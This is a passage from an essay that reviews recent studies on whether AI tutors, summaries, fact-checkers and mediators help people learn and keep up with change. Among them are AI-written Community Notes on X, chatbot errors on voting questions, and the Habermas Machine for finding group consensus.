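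MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an experiment in which short conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. Follow-up work suggested that the facts the model cited caused the reduction. But investigators have often studied the events behind such theories for years, and a model explaining a new technology would have much less evidence to cite.

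### What people know once the AI is gone

People can do well on a test with AI help and learn nothing, so the most useful studies test them without it. The largest recent one, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), studied 7,200 students. University teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, such as tutors that ask questions instead of giving answers. The researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools straight away and which got them a term later. In exams without AI, classes with the tools improved by 0.26 to 0.32 standard deviations more than the others. That would move a student in the middle of the class above about 60 per cent of it. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to about twice that size.

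Students also seem to learn from ordinary chatbots. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay about it. Students who had been allowed to use AI then got 63.5 per cent of the questions right on an unaided test, compared with 56.3 per cent for the others. A week later, their lead had shrunk from 7.2 percentage points to 3.9.

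The gains lasted for students who had AI explain things and faded for those who had it write the essay. However, the second group probably had fewer than ten people, and students chose how to use the AI.

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 students an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or unrelated videos between two practice tests for the GRE, an American graduate admissions exam. AI tutoring raised scores by about six percentage points more than the videos did, and human tutoring had about the same effect. The cheapest AI tutor cost 7 cents a session, compared with a typical rate of $75 an hour for a human tutor. But the students took the second test straight after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how much they remembered later.

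*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), a trial with British school pupils, found a similar benefit in science, of 0.33 standard deviations. Nearly a third of the pupils dropped out before the final test, more of them from the group without AI, which may have distorted the result.

Earlier results were worse. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did 48 per cent better during practice but 17 per cent worse in an exam without it. The researchers, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, also tested a version with hints designed by teachers. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) reports that this version reduced the harm but didn't clearly improve on having no AI. Bastani was also one of the many researchers on the 19-university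 trial, so the change in results is harder to attribute to differences between rival groups of researchers.

How people use AI seems to matter a great deal. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education* combined 12 trials of personalised AI learning aids and found an average benefit of 0.53 standard deviations. The trials varied so much that a new one could plausibly show anything from serious harm to a very large benefit.

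These studies also test whether AI helps people learn material that doesn't change. Li and colleagues excluded any class whose curriculum changed much during the trial, and the GRE tests vocabulary and school mathematics. A person trying to follow a changing economy would have to keep replacing what she had learned, and her teachers might be learning the new material at the same time.

### Feeling informed

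People can also overestimate how much they have learned from an AI explanation. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people saw charts meant to reveal how AI systems make decisions. When the charts came with an AI-written explanation, people rated their understanding about a third of a point higher and trusted the charts more. The study didn't test whether those ratings were accurate, and Rozenblit and Keil's experiments with zips and toilets showed that such ratings can be badly wrong.

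*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) measured both how much people learned and how much they thought they understood. Each of the 85 participants used either an ordinary chatbot or one of three versions designed to make users think harder. People with the ordinary chatbot felt they understood a lot but learned the least. Those who got hints learned the most, while those who had to explain the material judged their own understanding most accurately. With only about 20 people in each group, the ranking could easily change in a larger study.

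*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 participants. People who learned about a topic from AI summaries came away with shallower knowledge than people who used ordinary web search. Some participants then wrote advice based on what they had learned. Another 1,501 people, who didn't know which writers had used AI, found those writers' advice less helpful and less trustworthy (infoDOCKET, 2025).

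This seems to conflict with Contractor and Reyes' result, but their students could use AI alongside websites and an introductory text, and those with AI spent a larger share of their time reading and searching. AI may help people who use it to understand other sources and harm those who read only its summaries.

People may not notice how much a summary affects them, either. *First Impressions* (2026) gave people AI summaries alongside user reviews. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they ranked it that way. They were already sceptical of AI, so telling them to be sceptical might not have helped.

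All this weakens one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's reasons for hope, which is that they expect users to prefer honest and reliable models, so that competition between companies will improve them. Users can only choose based on what they notice. If the chatbot that teaches least leaves people feeling well informed, it may sell better than one that makes them work. In Li and colleagues' study, students learned more with the new tools, but their course ratings didn't detectably improve.

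### AI fact-checkers on X

AI fact-checking is already widely used on the social network X. In its Community Notes system, volunteers propose short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have also been able to propose notes, but people still rate them.

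In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86 per cent since then. In June 2026 a single AI program wrote 52 per cent of the notes that X showed. It also proposed the first note on 60 per cent of the posts where it competed with other writers. The researchers work for X's owner, which also makes the program, but the notes and ratings are public, so outsiders can check many of these figures.

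An outside test also found that AI notes did well. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, raters in the political centre and on the left scored the AI notes about 0.1 higher than the human ones, while raters on the right scored them only about 0.01 higher.

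A note rated helpful isn't necessarily accurate, though. Li and Bakker's AI also did best on subjects with well-established authorities, such as medicine, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. If that pattern holds more widely, AI fact-checkers will be least useful on the newest subjects, where people most need help.

### Fourteen per cent wrong

American elections are a good test of whether AI keeps up with change, because voting rules vary by place and often change between elections. Before the November 2026 midterms, researchers working for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, about 14 per cent of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or out of date, and about 6 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots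 are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, NPR).

In a nonprofit's test of chatbots on voting questions, Claude's answers were wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because part of the test used its interface for developers. The nonprofit said it got similar results from the ordinary website. The test didn't measure how often voters go wrong when they ask a neighbour or search the web themselves, so it can't show whether chatbots leave them worse informed. But voters could have got the right answer from their local election office, and they have little reason to call it when a chatbot gives them a fluent answer.

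In a harder test, the *Washington Post* analysed more than 3,000 voter guides that six chatbots produced for addresses across the country (Schaul and Duncan, 2026, *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri. Many errors came from inaccurate websites that seemed to be partly AI-made. This resembles the simulations in which an AI learns from everyone, including people who got their answers from AI.

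AI can still help people stay informed when someone carefully prepares the material it uses. Cynthia Macdonald (2026) describes University of Toronto studies of a chatbot built to explain where political parties stand. In the largest study, with 2,000 participants around the 2024 American election, young people learned more about the parties without becoming more attached to one.

### A machine for finding common ground

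AI might also help groups understand each other. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues published a study of the "Habermas Machine", a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a group writes an opinion on a question. One model drafts statements that the group might agree on, and another predicts how much each member would like them. The members then criticise the best draft, and the system revises it.

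The study involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, according to *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 56 per cent of participants preferred the AI's statements to a human mediator's. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) adds that groups were less divided afterwards and that the statements gave minorities a fair share of attention.

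The study is useful evidence about shared reality, because each member learns something about what the others will accept. But a group can agree on a false statement, and the study didn't test whether people knew more about the issue. The approach also wouldn't help much with a technology so new that the members had no opinions about it yet.

### Five times as much to learn

Even a perfect explanation takes time to read. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that an AI mediator can handle thousands of opinions, but people's participation is still "bounded by human attention". In the earlier model, a woman could learn 100 things a year, but she would need to learn 500 if half of her 1,000 things changed each year.

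No study of AI tutoring suggests a gain close to fivefold. In Contractor and Reyes' study, students with AI got about an eighth more answers right than students given the same time without it. Lucky guesses may hide some of the gain, and newer models may teach better than GPT-4o, which the study used. But the newer AI tutors in Northcutt and colleagues' study only matched human tutors.

A better reply is that AI can tell her what to ignore. If only 200 of the 1,000 things mattered to her, she could keep up with all of them by learning 100 a year. Good filtering would help her as much as learning five times as fast. It would also give whoever designs the filter a lot of influence over what she knows.

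### What gets left out

Short explanations have a similar problem, because someone has to decide what to omit. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes a study in which skilled readers understood a text less accurately from an AI summary than from the original, possibly because the summary lacked important details. Language models also tend to overgeneralise, according to the survey. For example, a summary of a drug trial might report that a treatment works but omit that nobody over 70 took part.

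Human teachers simplify too, and an AI has the advantage that people can keep asking it questions. Dana Moshkovitz got through OpenAI's hard-to-read proof partly by asking another model what each piece was for. She knew what to ask, but a 75-year-old patient who doesn't know that trials can exclude people her age won't ask whether a particular trial did. To give her a good explanation, an AI would have to mention the exceptions that apply to her without being asked, which requires knowing quite a lot about her.

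### A different answer for everyone

Explanations tailored to each person may not create common knowledge, just as the CD in the Mexican experiment did not. In *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, Hsu reports that researchers studying how chatbots answer voters think it is too early for firm conclusions about bias. Some variation in the answers is harmless, since people in different districts need different ballots.

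AI explanations can be public. A Community Note appears under the post for everyone, and readers know that others can see it. Everyone in a group using the Habermas Machine reads the same statement. A chatbot could likewise keep to a text that anyone can look up, while adapting its examples and vocabulary to each person.

### Trust without a track record

An AI needs time to build a track record, and people may have to choose whom to believe before any AI has one, as the blogger who predicted epistemic collapse pointed out.

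An AI can build a track record quickly on forecasts that can be checked soon. Suppose one forecaster is right 90 per cent of the time and another 80 per cent. After about a hundred yes-or-no questions, people could usually tell which was better. An AI could answer that many in an afternoon, and if the questions were about next week, people could score it within days. But a forecast of what a pension will buy in 2050 can't be scored until 2050. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that trust earned on checkable questions will extend to others. That is reasonable if the questions are similar, but being right about next week's interest rates is weak evidence of being right about an economy that doesn't exist yet. The track record may also belong to a model that has since been replaced.

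Moorhouse replied to the blogger that even if a source lacks a long record, people can always examine its reasoning and warn others if it is bad. The blogger accepted that a careful person would listen to an AI with an excellent record, but doubted that the whole public would, especially if the AI became politically divisive. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly worry that people might respond to very persuasive AI by becoming more stubborn and rejecting good advice along with bad. X's experience suggests a partial solution. Readers don't have to trust the AI that wrote a note, because people who usually disagree have already approved it.

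### What would make the tools dependable

Moorhouse's reply works best if many people get the same explanation. An expert who finds a mistake in one public text can correct it for everyone who relies on it, but no one can check a million separate explanations. X has tried something close to this. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a system in which AI drafts a note, people rate it and suggest changes, and the AI revises it. But a note's status locks after two weeks without changes. An explanation of how banks choose borrowers would instead need a date after which readers should stop relying on it unless someone had checked it again.

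Links to sources also help only if the sources are good. States United's *AI and Elections* cites a study commissioned by the *New York Times* that found Google's AI Overviews often linked to pages that didn't support the answer. The *Washington Post* found cases where the cited page matched the chatbot's answer and both were wrong. AI tools would be more reliable if they had to trace each claim to whoever first established it, such as the election office that set a deadline.

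People could also compare answers from different companies' chatbots. If two chatbots were each wrong 14 per cent of the time, independently, both would be wrong on only about 2 per cent of questions. In the voting test, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question, so comparing answers would probably have caught many errors. The benefit shrinks if the chatbots rely on the same bad websites or tend to give similar answers, as they did with metaphors for time.

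Using several providers would also protect against omissions, because raters on X can reject bad notes but can't supply missing ones. One company's program writes half of the notes shown, so the subjects it tends to overlook are left to the remaining writers. They do find things it misses, since 30 per cent of the posts with a helpful note have only notes by people. Those volunteers may be harder to keep if they come to feel that the AI makes their work unnecessary.
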